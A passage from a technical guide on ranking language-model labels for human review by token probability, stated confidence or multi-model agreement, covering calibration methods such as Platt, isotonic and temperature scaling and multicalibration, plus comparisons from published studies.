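| Qwen3 30B | 83.5% | 0.710 | 0.155 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.8% | 0.718 | 0.211 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.6% | 0.683 | 0.179 |
| GLM-4 9B | 86.2% | 0.809 | 0.086 |

In both families, the larger model's probabilities separated right labels from wrong ones less well than the smaller model's. This was true for Gemma even though the larger model was more accurate, so measuring accuracy is no substitute for testing this separation. GLM-4 is an exception to the general overconfidence, with an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04 on the other three tasks without any correction.

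Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3 4B further on example answers from their seven tasks, four of them classification. Its average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 and its ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Reinforcement learning and preference optimisation on the same data made its confidence less reliable. Training on example answers can improve both how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how closely it matches the model's accuracy, but it takes many labelled examples and a model whose weights the team can change.

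When labels are subjective, the result depends on how the team defines a right label. Suppose three of a comment's five annotators call it hateful, and the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.60. If the majority decides, the model is right on every such comment at only 60% confidence, so it looks badly underconfident. If the reference is the answer of one annotator picked at random, the model is right 60% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated. Under the majority rule, these comments also lower the AUROC because their labels are right but their scores are low.

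Some evidence suggests that the probabilities follow human votes. Wang and Li found that the full set of stated probabilities was closer to the distribution of votes than the label alone, for all three models and on both datasets with repeated judgements. On hate speech, using the probabilities instead of the label reduced the distance from 0.232 to 0.178 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.293 to 0.268 for GPT-5.6 Luna, on a measure that is 0 for identical distributions. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) is more pessimistic about emotions and cites earlier work in which models generally struggled to predict where people disagree.

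A model that reasons in writing before it labels needs a separate test, because a good AUROC without reasoning doesn't show how well the probabilities after reasoning separate right labels from wrong ones. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling answers and found that pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question at all, and confidence after reasoning as an estimate of whether this particular answer is correct.

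### Correcting the scale

The three standard methods of recalibration differ in the shape of the function they fit to the human labels.

Platt scaling, which John Platt devised for an older type of classifier, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

where $s$ is the original score, for instance the log-odds of the label probability, and $c'$ is the corrected confidence. The fitting procedure chooses $a$ and $b$ to make the observed pattern of right and wrong labels as probable as possible. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = -0.4$, a label probability of 0.99 becomes 0.81, 0.95 becomes 0.69 and 0.70 becomes 0.48. Two parameters need few labels, but an S-curve can't fit every pattern of error.

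Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as the score rises. Suppose four groups of 25 comments, ordered from lowest to highest score, have accuracies of 0.60, 0.84, 0.76 and 0.96. Accuracy falls between the second and third groups, so the method merges them and gives both their combined accuracy of 0.80. The fitted function rises in steps, which can follow any rising pattern but needs more labels. It also creates ties. Half of the comments in this example end up at 0.80, and a team that can judge only some of them should use the original scores to order them.

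Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_\ell(T) = \frac{e^{z_\ell / T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k / T}}$$

where $z_\ell$ is the logit of label $\ell$. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them, while the top label stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of their post-trained models.

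*Pinocchio* (2026) notes that Platt's curve leaves the AUROC unchanged, as any increasing function does, but the curve is increasing only if $a$ is positive. If $a$ is negative, errors became more common as confidence rose, and the correction reverses the order of the queue.

Temperature scaling also keeps the order when there are two labels, because the top probability depends only on the gap between two logits. With three or more labels, it can change the order. For example, one comment has label probabilities of 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01, and another has 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The first has the lower top probability, so people review it first. At $T = 2$, the top probabilities become 0.49 and 0.46, so people review the second comment first. Raising the temperature shifts probability from the top label to weaker ones, and the second comment has two labels at 0.20 that gain from this.

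Such changes in order are a side effect and can improve or worsen the ranking. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about another model's internal state, fitted several kinds of correction on a random half of its data. Nearly every confidence measure then had a low ECE, but the measures still differed in AUROC. When *Pinocchio* tested its scores on subject areas they had not been trained on, recalibration restored their calibration but not their lost ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

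### Correcting groups separately

A correction can improve the ranking if it treats different kinds of comment differently. Suppose a model labels 100 comments "hateful" with a probability of 0.9, and 60 of the labels are right. It labels another 100 "not hateful" with a probability of 0.8, and 95 are right. If people judge the labels with the lowest probability first, they start with the "not hateful" group, which has far fewer errors. The AUROC is only 0.25, far worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. If the team replaces each group's probability with its accuracy, 0.60 and 0.95, the AUROC rises to 0.75. The whole improvement comes from swapping the order of the two groups, because the order within each group hasn't changed.

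Candès and colleagues explain that if a model is too confident on one group and not confident enough on another, people label far too many examples from the second group. In the extreme case, people check every label in a group the model got entirely right. To address this, Candès and colleagues use multicalibration, an algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018) that adjusts uncertainty scores until they match the error rate in every group at every level of uncertainty.

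It works on a small set of examples that people have labelled. Each example has an uncertainty $U_i$ between 0 and 1, which should equal the chance that its label is wrong. The team chooses the groups, which may overlap, divides the uncertainty scale into bins and sets a tolerance $\tau$. For every combination of group and bin, the algorithm computes

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \left( \mathbf{1}\{Y_i \neq \hat{Y}_i\} - U_i \right)$$

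where $I$ is the set of examples in that group and bin, $Y_i$ is the human label and $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{Y_i \neq \hat{Y}_i\}$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. So $\Delta$ is the actual error rate minus the average uncertainty. If it is larger than $\tau$ in either direction, the algorithm adds $\Delta$ to the uncertainty of every example in the set.

Suppose 40 comments from a gaming forum have an average uncertainty of 0.10, but 14 of their labels are wrong. The error rate is 0.35, so the algorithm raises all 40 uncertainties by 0.25. Some of these comments now fall into a higher bin, where they may make a previously correct average wrong. If a comment also belongs to a second group, such as very short comments, its new uncertainty changes that group's average too. The algorithm goes through all the combinations again and stops only after a full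 pass with no changes. The team then applies the same corrections to the comments nobody has labelled.

Candès and colleagues tested this correction on news articles that GPT-4o had labelled as left, centre or right, using the model's stated confidence. They divided the articles into five groups by the source's political leaning, with three bins of uncertainty. Without the correction, people did not have to label 13.7% of the articles, and with it, 16.7%, while errors stayed under 5%. The gain is modest, about the size of the variation between repeated runs, but the grouping was very simple.

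Finer groups would contain too few labels. Five groups and three bins make 15 combinations, so 200 human labels would leave about 13 in each. If the true error rate is 20%, an estimate from 13 examples is typically off by about 11 percentage points. A team with a small labelled set should correct for only two or three large groups that it has reason to suspect, and set the tolerance well above the sampling error.

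### Amazon's test of calibration with few labels

In *Label with Confidence*, Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024) studied how many human labels recalibration takes, using product data at Amazon. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 7.8 million product classification examples and then gave it 12 new yes/no tasks, such as whether an item is a SIM card. Each task had roughly 700 to 2,500 products with human labels. For each of the two answers, yes and no, they took the largest logit of any matching token, and then converted the two logits to probabilities.

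They compared temperature scaling with vector scaling, which gives each label its own multiplier and offset, so it can correct "yes" and "no" answers differently. They measured adaptive calibration error, which is similar to ECE but weights every bin equally. Without either correction, the error averaged 0.070 over the 12 tasks.

| Human labels from the task | Lowest average error | Random sample, vector scaling |
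|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.063 | 0.069 |
| 50 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.042 |

With ten labels, every method made calibration worse than leaving the scores alone. Labels from other tasks hardly helped. The best calibration error they achieved was 0.068, though it varied less from task to task. With 100 labels from the task itself, the error fell by 46% under the best of six combinations of sampling and scaling methods, chosen after seeing the results. The best sampling method concentrated labels on examples whose scores changed most under a correction borrowed from similar tasks, but a plain random sample reduced the error by 40%, which is good enough for most teams.

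The second half of the study used the scores to combine Llama 2 with two more expensive models, Flan-UL2 and Claude Instant. With calibrated scores, a weighted vote of all three raised F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by 4.6% at seven times the cost of Llama 2 alone. The study also tested a cascade, which runs the cheapest model first and the next one only when the scores so far suggest that it will help. The cascade raised F1 by 5.8% at 3.2 times the cost of Llama 2 with calibrated scores, but by only 1.6% at 1.9 times the cost with uncalibrated scores.

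The benefit of calibration in the cascade is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because Hovsepian and colleagues tried more configurations with calibrated scores than without and reported the best result for each. They also didn't report AUROC, so it's unclear whether the calibrated scores would have given people a better selection of products to judge.

### A pilot on the team's own data

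Published results vary so much by task and model that a team has to test its own scores. It should first finalize the labelling model, the prompt and the selection score, then draw a pilot sample at random from the whole collection and have people label it. A sample of only low-scoring examples would not show how many errors have high scores.

The number of errors in the pilot limits what the team can learn from it. If the labelling model is 95% accurate, a pilot of 200 examples contains about 10 wrong labels, though chance could make it anywhere from 5 to 16. The table gives the range that would contain the measured AUROC 95% of the time if the true value were 0.75, again assuming two bell curves.

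| Accuracy | Pilot size | Expected errors | Range of measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 200 | 30 | 0.66–0.84 |
| 95% | 200 | 10 | 0.60–0.90 |
| 95% | 500 | 25 | 0.65–0.85 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 50 | 0.68–0.82 |

If the pilot contains only ten errors, chance could make the same scores look almost useless or excellent, so the team should always compute an interval for the AUROC. It can do this by bootstrapping, which means drawing 200 examples from the pilot with replacement, calculating the AUROC, and repeating this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses this method but resamples whole facts, each with all its related examples. A team whose comments come in threads should resample whole threads, since comments in one thread tend to share the same errors.

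A small pilot is just as weak a test of calibration. If a perfectly calibrated model is right 80% of the time in each of five bins, with 40 comments per bin, chance variation alone would give it an average ECE of about 0.05. The linear-probe study mentions the common rule that an ECE below that level is good. If the team also wants to recalibrate, it has to fit the correction on one part of the pilot and test it on another, or the result will look too good.

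The team should then repeat the calculation for each label and for any subgroup it cares about, such as language or source. A good overall AUROC may only mean that the model is less sure, and more often wrong, when it answers "hateful". Sorting by score would send people nearly all the "hateful" labels but would not help them find the hateful comments that the model labelled harmless. If one label in ten is "hateful", though, a pilot of 200 comments has only 20 of them. Drawing an extra random sample of comments with that label is the way to get a usable answer with the least extra labelling, as long as the team leaves the sample out of the overall figures or gives it less weight.

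AUROC covers the whole ranking, while a budget usually reaches only the bottom of it. A review curve is more direct. The team sorts the pilot from the lowest score to the highest and counts the errors that would remain after reviewing a share $h$:

$$R(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \mathbf{1}\{r_i > hn\}$$

where $n$ is the size of the pilot, $w_i$ is 1 if label $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $r_i$ is its position in the order. For a pilot of 200 with 30 errors and an AUROC of about 0.75, the curve might look like this:

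| Share reviewed | Errors corrected | Labels still wrong | Still wrong after random review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 10% | 9 | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 14 | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| 40% | 21 | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Random review gives a straight line, and the distance between that line and the curve measures how much the scores improve on choosing at random. The curve assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, and it only estimates the errors left in the full dataset.

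In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) drew such curves for datasets of English sentences and their translations into formal logic. They ordered the items by a language model's verdict on each translation, starting with the ones it was unsure about. On FOLIO, the larger dataset, people had to review 20% of the items to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 76% in random order. This comparison overstates the value of the ordering, because the model also rewrote the translations it rejected, so review started from a better dataset. When a model rewrote every translation and people reviewed the results in random order, they had to review 61% to reach the same accuracy. A team drawing its own curve should start both lines from the same labels.

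At 95% accuracy the curve is as uncertain as the AUROC. If three of ten errors fall in the lowest-scored tenth of the pilot, the best estimate is that reviewing that tenth finds 30% of all errors, with a 95% interval from 7% to 65%. Reviewing a random tenth would find 10% on average, so the scores could still be useless. Getting 30 errors would take about 600 human judgements, more than half of the team's budget of 1,000. A team that can't spare that many judgements can still review the lowest scores first, but it has little basis for claiming how many errors remain.

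## Choosing between token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement

A review curve works for any selection score, so the pilot that tests the label probability can also test the alternatives, mainly stated confidence and agreement scores. These two also work with the many strong models that return no token probabilities.

### Asking the model how sure it is

In a one-step request, the model gives the label and its confidence in the same reply. The best-known wording comes from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023). As Kim and Kang reproduce it, the prompt asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct" and forbids any other text. The model writes its guess on one line and a number from 0 to 1 on the next. For 10,000 comments, the team still makes 10,000 requests, the same number as for labels alone, but pays for a few more tokens in each.

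In a two-step request, the team first asks the model for a label, then shows it the comment and the label and asks how likely the label is to be right. This doubles the number of requests but leaves the tested labelling prompt unchanged. Adding a confidence request to that prompt can change the labels. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, had ChatGPT label training data for a classifier, with and without a request for a confidence score. On a paraphrase task where ChatGPT supplied every label, the classifier's F1 was 65.9 without the request and 58.6 with it. On five other tasks the two scores differed by at most 3.4 points, so some of the paraphrase gap may be noise from training the classifier.

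The team can also use the second request to ask the model whether the label is true or false, then read the probability of "True". Kadavath and colleagues used this method in 2022. The probability is a finer score than a written number, but this method needs token probabilities.

Kim and Kang's results are evidence against using two-step requests to have one model check another's labels. They asked models to rate their confidence in answers without saying who had written them. On average, models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of pairs the two answers got the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer got more. Models also gave their own wrong answers slightly more confidence than other models' wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related bias in chat models, which were more confident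 in an answer they had given than in the same answer attributed to the user.

When models state their confidence, the most common problem is that they give the same few high numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to maths problems from three open-weight models. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of its answers, and the confidence values for its wrong answers also clustered at the high end. If 3,000 comments share a confidence of 0.95 and the budget covers only some of them, which ones people see is a matter of chance.

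Averaging several stated confidences for each example breaks up the ties. Li and colleagues averaged over seven prompts, and *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) averaged over ten trials. But stated confidence then requires as many replies as an agreement score. A team that collects seven one-step replies also has seven labels, and should test whether counting the labels works better than averaging the confidences.

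Stated confidence may add information to the token probabilities. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, produces it. When they copied the model's internal state from just after an answer it was unsure of into a run where it had been confident, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in that run had not changed. So the model had already formed an estimate by the end of the answer, before it had to write a confidence. This estimate also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not. It is therefore worth trying the two scores together, but the extra variation may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 in this study, which is ordinary.

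### Getting the label more than once

A team can get repeated labels by running the same prompt with some randomness, by rewording the prompt or by using different models. Rerunning the same prompt is easiest, but if the model answers without reasoning, the team learns nothing beyond the label probability. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, a label with a probability of 0.8 will come up in about eight of ten runs, so the team pays for ten requests to get a rough estimate of a number it could have read from one. Repeated runs make sense when the interface doesn't return the probabilities or when the model reasons before it labels.

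Rewording a prompt changes the model's input, so it can reveal uncertainty that repeating the same prompt can't. Li and colleagues wrote seven prompts for each task. The first was a plain instruction. Others put the text before the instruction, paraphrased the instruction, or turned it into a true-or-false, open or multiple-choice question. The last suggested an answer ("I think the following two sentences are paraphrases") and asked ChatGPT whether it agreed. They used the majority answer as the label and the entropy of the seven answers as the score for selecting examples.

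Rewording the instruction seven ways usually produced a better classifier than running the plain instruction seven times. It did so in 22 of 24 comparisons, which covered six datasets with ChatGPT supplying 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the training labels and people the rest. When the prompt was repeated unchanged, most items got the same label every time, so the agreement score couldn't rank them. Part of the gain came from the labels, since the majority label across seven wordings was also somewhat more accurate. On tweets about abortion, with ChatGPT supplying every label, the classifier's F1 was 53.6 with reworded prompts and 47.8 with the repeated one.

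Reworded prompts take work beyond the cost of running them, because the team has to check each wording. A confusing wording creates disagreement unrelated to the comment. Agreement scores are also coarse. With two labels and seven prompts, the only possible scores are 4/7, 5/7, 6/7 and 1. If token probabilities are available, averaging the label probability over the seven prompts gives a finer ranking at the same cost.

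### Why studies reach opposite conclusions

Tian and colleagues found that, for assistants that had gone through post-training, stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling answers. In 2024, Ni and colleagues preferred token probabilities on less common questions, while Xiong and colleagues found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. Some of the conflict comes from differences in models and measures, but Kim and Kang show that the measurement itself can determine the result.

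When a study changes the prompt, the answers usually change too, so any difference in results could come from the scores or from the answers. Kim and Kang avoided this by scoring the same answers under different prompts. They used Tian and colleagues' one-step prompt to get an answer and a stated confidence from five open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets. They then placed each answer after several different prompts and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities each time. The question, the stated confidence and the verdict on correctness also stayed the same.

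| Score | Average AUROC | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.149 |
| Token probability after the question and an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.562 |
| Token probability in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.732 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | – |

Stated confidence appears to rank answers better than token probabilities read after the bare question, but usually worse than token probabilities read in the original prompt. When Kim and Kang moved from the bare question to the original prompt, the AUROC of the token score rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. In eight of them, the better signal changed, with 95% intervals that excluded a tie in both settings. The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

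Most of the improvement came from the instruction to answer briefly. Asking for a probability barely changed the ranking. The instruction to be brief probably helped because a chat model normally answers a bare question in a sentence. Without it, a one-word answer has a low probability even when it is right, and the score depends partly on how natural the word is as the start of a reply.

Calibration results are even less stable, because they also depend on how hard the questions are. The token scores were mostly too low after the bare question, and too high in all 20 combinations with the original prompt. When a model got fewer than half of the questions right, the scores after the bare question were always closer to its accuracy, but when it got more than half right, the scores from the original prompt were closer in eight cases out of ten. Two studies that measured everything in the same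 way could therefore reach different conclusions about which prompt gives better calibrated probabilities if one used easy questions and the other used hard ones.

It is best to read the label probability in the prompt that produced the label. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, which came from the short-guess instruction alone. The token score for these answers had an AUROC of 0.775 in the prompt that produced them, 0.730 in Tian and colleagues' prompt and 0.573 after the bare question. A team that changes its prompt halfway through also needs a new cutoff and a new recalibration, since a correction fitted in one prompt did not carry over to another. It needs both, too, if an open-weight model scores labels that a closed model produced, because an answer from elsewhere gets a lower token score than one the model has just generated in that prompt.

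Keeping the prompt fixed matters less for most labelling tasks than one would expect from the headline figures. When Kim and Kang listed the options and asked for a letter, changing the prompt shifted the difference in AUROC between the signals by 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better. But the shifts were 0.12 and 0.17 for one of the five models, Qwen3.5-9B, so keeping the prompt fixed is still worthwhile.

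### Comparisons on labelling tasks

Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, made the comparison closest to the one a labelling team needs. Three models labelled the stance of tweets, the ideology of sentences from political books and the framing of news about gun violence. Farr and colleagues measured the area under a review curve showing the share of errors found, in per cent, so a random order gets about 50. These are the averages over the three tasks:

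| Selection score | GPT-4o | Flan-UL2 | Llama 3.1 8B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 63.3 | 48.9 | 52.9 | 55.0 |
| Stated confidence, in words | 60.2 | 52.8 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Probability of the top token | 55.5 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 57.9 |
| Gap between the top two log probabilities | 65.9 | 63.7 | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| Sum of gaps over models that agree | 67.7 | 65.6 | 67.0 | 66.8 |

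The figures look low because this area can't reach 100. If $e$ is the share of wrong labels, the area is

$$A = \frac{e}{2} + (1 - e) \times \text{AUROC}$$

About a third of the labels were wrong, so an area of 66.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75, 64.2 to 0.71 and 55.0 to only 0.57.

For the two smaller models, stated confidence was no better than chance, or barely better. For GPT-4o, it performed almost as well as the gap in probability between the top two labels, and slightly better on ideology. Model strength evidently affects the usefulness of stated confidence far more than that of token scores, so a team that read only the Llama results would wrongly dismiss stated confidence for a stronger model.

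The top token's probability did poorly mostly because of how it was computed. On ideology, it gave GPT-4o a score of 42.4, worse than a random order. Farr and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o spreading its probability over tokens outside the permitted labels, even on easy items. This problem doesn't affect the gap between two permitted labels, and renormalising over the permitted labels would have removed it.

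dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, tested two-step stated confidence on 6,000 tweets from 16 disasters. Four models decided whether a tweet was useful for humanitarian aid or which of five kinds of information it contained. A disaster manager would then review the 20% of tweets with the lowest stated confidence. This beat a random 20% in every case but one, Mistral 7B on a cyclone in Vanuatu.

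Reviewing a random fifth of the tweets would correct 20% of the errors. The published accuracies imply that, on the first task, reviewing the fifth with the lowest stated confidence corrected about 50% of GPT-4o's errors and 42% of GPT-4o mini's, but only about 25% of those by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On the second task, the figures were about 62%, 50%, 32% and 35%, in the same order. Farr and colleagues' results show the same pattern, which holds for both one-step and two-step requests. All these figures assume that the reviewers never make mistakes.

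dela Cruz and colleagues also tried showing the model a list of up to 100 labelled tweets and asking it to pick the ones most likely to be wrong. This is much cheaper. For Llama, 100 separate requests took 18.4 seconds and one request for the whole list took 3. But the replies often had the wrong number of tweets or altered identification codes, and some models even corrected the grammar of tweets they were supposed to copy. Shuffling the list changed the selection. They judged separate requests more reliable, which is right for most of the models. GPT-4o is an exception on the first task, where a majority over ten shuffled lists of 100 found as many errors as its separate ratings or more for all six disasters. Comparing tweets side by side may help a strong model, provided the team checks every reply for missing and invented items.

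CoAnnotating compared stated confidence with agreement, measured as entropy over the seven prompts. Entropy led to a better classifier in 21 of 24 comparisons. On AG News, the news topic dataset, 94.3% of the stated confidences were between 0.8 and 1. On the paraphrase task, labels with higher stated confidence agreed less often with the human labels. The model was GPT-3.5, so the finding on stated confidence is probably out of date for strong models. Li and colleagues had no token probabilities to compare with either signal.

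HyPAC measures the difference in money. Its main method divides work among two models and people, but Zeng and colleagues also report results for one model plus people, using Candès and colleagues' procedure to set the review cutoff. In this one-model setup, Qwen3 4B answered some questions without extended reasoning, people answered the rest, and the error rate had to stay below 5%. The figures are savings compared with having people answer everything.

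| Task | Token score | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 48.97% | 37.64% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 70.85% | 66.22% |
| MATH-L5 (harder maths) | 62.98% | 67.64% |
| Zebra-Logic (logic puzzles) | 43.76% | 1.11% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 62.13% | 30.49% |

On Zebra-Logic, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so poorly that almost every puzzle had to go to a person. On the harder maths problems, it saved more than the token score, but both methods' savings varied by 15 points or more between repeated runs. When the model used extended reasoning, the token score saved more on all five tasks. On two of them, stated confidence cost more than using people alone, presumably because the team paid for long reasoning and still needed people for nearly everything.

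The HyPAC token score averages the probabilities of all the tokens the model generated, so it is not a label probability. For a maths problem, those tokens include the whole written solution, and an uncertain step in the middle lowers the score even if the final answer follows with near certainty. A one-token label has no such steps. The HyPAC tasks also have answers that anyone can check, and Zeng and colleagues treat a human answer as equivalent to 32,768 generated tokens, whatever the task. Their results are a good reason to test token scores first, but they don't show how much a team would save by using the scores on hateful comments.

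In Cook and Song's study, which gives the closest support for short labels, token scores also did much better than stated confidence when open-weight models labelled without reasoning. Together, the comparisons favour token probabilities for small and medium-sized models. For the strongest closed models, stated confidence is a reasonable default, and Gligorić and colleagues use it as the input to their method for estimating quantities.

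### Models that reason, and models trained to state confidence

Token probabilities and stated confidence take little extra compute, but both are weaker signals when a model writes out its reasoning. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on maths and factual questions in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. The probability of the final answer's tokens had an average AUROC of 0.622. Averaging over the whole response, including the reasoning, gave 0.655, and stated confidence gave 0.635, even with the best of ten prompts. Agreement over 100 further responses gave 0.836.

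Running 10,000 comments 100 times each is impractical for a labelling team. Zollo and colleagues offer a substitute that needs far fewer runs and no human labels. They took 400 questions from each dataset and generated 1,400 responses. They trained a simple regression on half of the questions to predict from the model's internal state whether another response would give the same answer, then used the other half to recalibrate its predictions. The regression then scores every new answer from a single run. Its AUROC was 0.708, or 0.705 with a separate open-weight model's representation of the text, which also works for closed models. This is far below full agreement but better than the other single-run scores.

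A high agreement score was also a less reliable sign of accuracy on factual questions than on maths. Its expected calibration error was 0.037 on maths and 0.144 on factual questions. A model that miscalculates will often get a different result next time, but one that has learned a wrong fact is likely to repeat it in every run.

A team that controls the model's weights could instead train it to state better confidence. The usual method rewards the model for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score. An answer given with 0.9 confidence loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that this method gives the model little chance to learn when a low number, such as 0.2, would be better. The model learns only from the numbers it writes, and before this training it rarely writes low ones.

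Their remedy is to train the model on examples first. They sampled 50 answers to each maths question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score, which was 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 60% were right, a right answer got 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. They drew equal numbers of examples at every target value, so that the model practised writing low numbers as often as high ones. It learned the reasoning only from right answers.

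With both stages, the AUROC of Qwen3 8B's stated confidence rose from 71.9% to 86.3% on maths, but only from 65.7% to 71.3% on other kinds of question. The result on other questions is the better guide for a team that labels comments with a model somebody else has trained. The answer format also affected the AUROC on maths, which was 79.6% with just "low", "medium" and "high" and 84.1% with whole numbers from 0 to 9. A team with enough labelled examples to train on its own task may do better, but it could also use those examples to train a classifier.

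### When several models agree

A second model can reveal errors that the labelling model makes with full confidence. For example, if the labelling model always labels sarcasm as praise but the second model labels a sarcastic comment correctly, the two labels disagree and the comment goes to a person.

Suppose there are two labels and the team has two models that are each right on 85% of comments. Whenever the models disagree, exactly one is wrong, and since they are equally accurate, it is the labelling model half the time. If people review 1,000 disagreements, they will correct about 500 of its errors. That is more than the roughly 440 they would correct using a label probability with an AUROC of 0.75, but it requires 10,000 more model requests. The team can still use the label probability to decide which disagreements people see first.

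Farr and colleagues' combined score adds up the gaps between the top two labels over all the models that chose the same label, so an example scores highly when several models agree and each is confident. On stance, this raised the area under their curve by 4 to 7 points for each model, and people could find about half of Flan-UL2's errors by reviewing a fifth of the tweets. On ideology, however, the combined score did worse than the single-model gap, by 6.0 points for Flan-UL2 and 4.3 for Llama. Other models' votes help only if they carry information about the labelling model's errors.

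*Double Triangle Annotation* relies much more heavily on agreement. It describes a project to copy names, addresses and consulting hours from French medical directories of 1887 to 1906. Two models from different developers read each page. The system accepts the text for a field if both models give the same answer, and otherwise a person decides. A second pair of models with its own reviewer repeats the work, and an expert settles the remaining differences. Agreement between models settled more than 85% of 13,595 fields. On a test page of 380 fields, the final text had a word error rate of 0.003.

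The argument for accepting agreed fields is a multiplication. If two models have error rates of $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ and their errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \epsilon_1 \epsilon_2$$

Multiplying the error rates of 0.087 and 0.044 gives about 0.004. The true risk of both models agreeing on a wrong reading should be lower still, because two models that both misread an address will usually misread it differently. The error rates are per word, though, and a field with several words is more likely to contain a mistake. The first reviewer had to correct 18.4% of the fields.

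The more serious difficulty is that the models' errors may not be independent. When two models both get an address wrong, they can write different wrong texts, and the disagreement reveals the error. But when there are only two possible labels, two wrong models always agree, so the number of errors missed depends entirely on how often both models mislabel the same comment. The table shows this for 10,000 comments and two models that are each 85% accurate.

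| Chance that the second model is wrong when the first is | Disagreements | Wrong labels both models agree on |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (independent errors) | 2,550 | 225 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 750 |
| 80% | 600 | 1,200 |

When the models share more errors, they agree more often, which leaves fewer examples for people to judge. A team that tracks only the agreement rate will think the project is going better in the last row than in the first.

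Language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard's questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Choosing models from different developers, as *Double Triangle Annotation* recommends, is sensible but doesn't make their errors independent. If the trend has continued, this choice protects a team less in late 2026 than it did in 2025.

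A majority vote among three models has the same weakness. If two models make the same mistake on a comment, their wrong label is accepted even if the third disagrees. Requiring all three to agree would send that comment to a person, which is safer but leaves more comments for people to judge.

In the pilot, the team can measure the overlap by taking the examples that the labelling model got wrong and counting how often the second model gave the same wrong label. If it did so for 15 of 30 errors, the best estimate is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 69%. Even the lower figure is twice the rate expected if the errors were independent and the second model had 85% accuracy. The cheaper of two possible second models may be the better choice if it shares fewer errors with the labelling model. *Double Triangle Annotation* also has people check a random sample of the fields where the models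 agree as the work goes on, which is the only way to notice if the overlap changes.

### Which signal to use

A team should collect every signal that takes few requests on the pilot before trying one that takes many. A label probability, a one-step confidence and a second model's label together take two or three requests per example. To compare the signals, the team should resample the same examples for all the scores and compute the interval for the difference in AUROC. Kim and Kang advise against naming a winner if that interval includes zero, as it often will with a pilot of 200 examples. In that case, the signal that takes fewer requests is the sensible choice.

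| Signal | Access needed | Requests per example | Typical failure | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability without reasoning | Token probabilities | 1 | High for errors the model makes consistently; shifts with the prompt | First choice for open-weight models and hosted models that return it |
| One-step stated confidence | Text only | 1 | Bunches at a few high values; can change the labels | Strong closed models on a small budget |
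| Two-step stated confidence | Text only | 2 | Bunches at high values; favours the model's own answers | Strong closed models whose labelling prompt must stay fixed |
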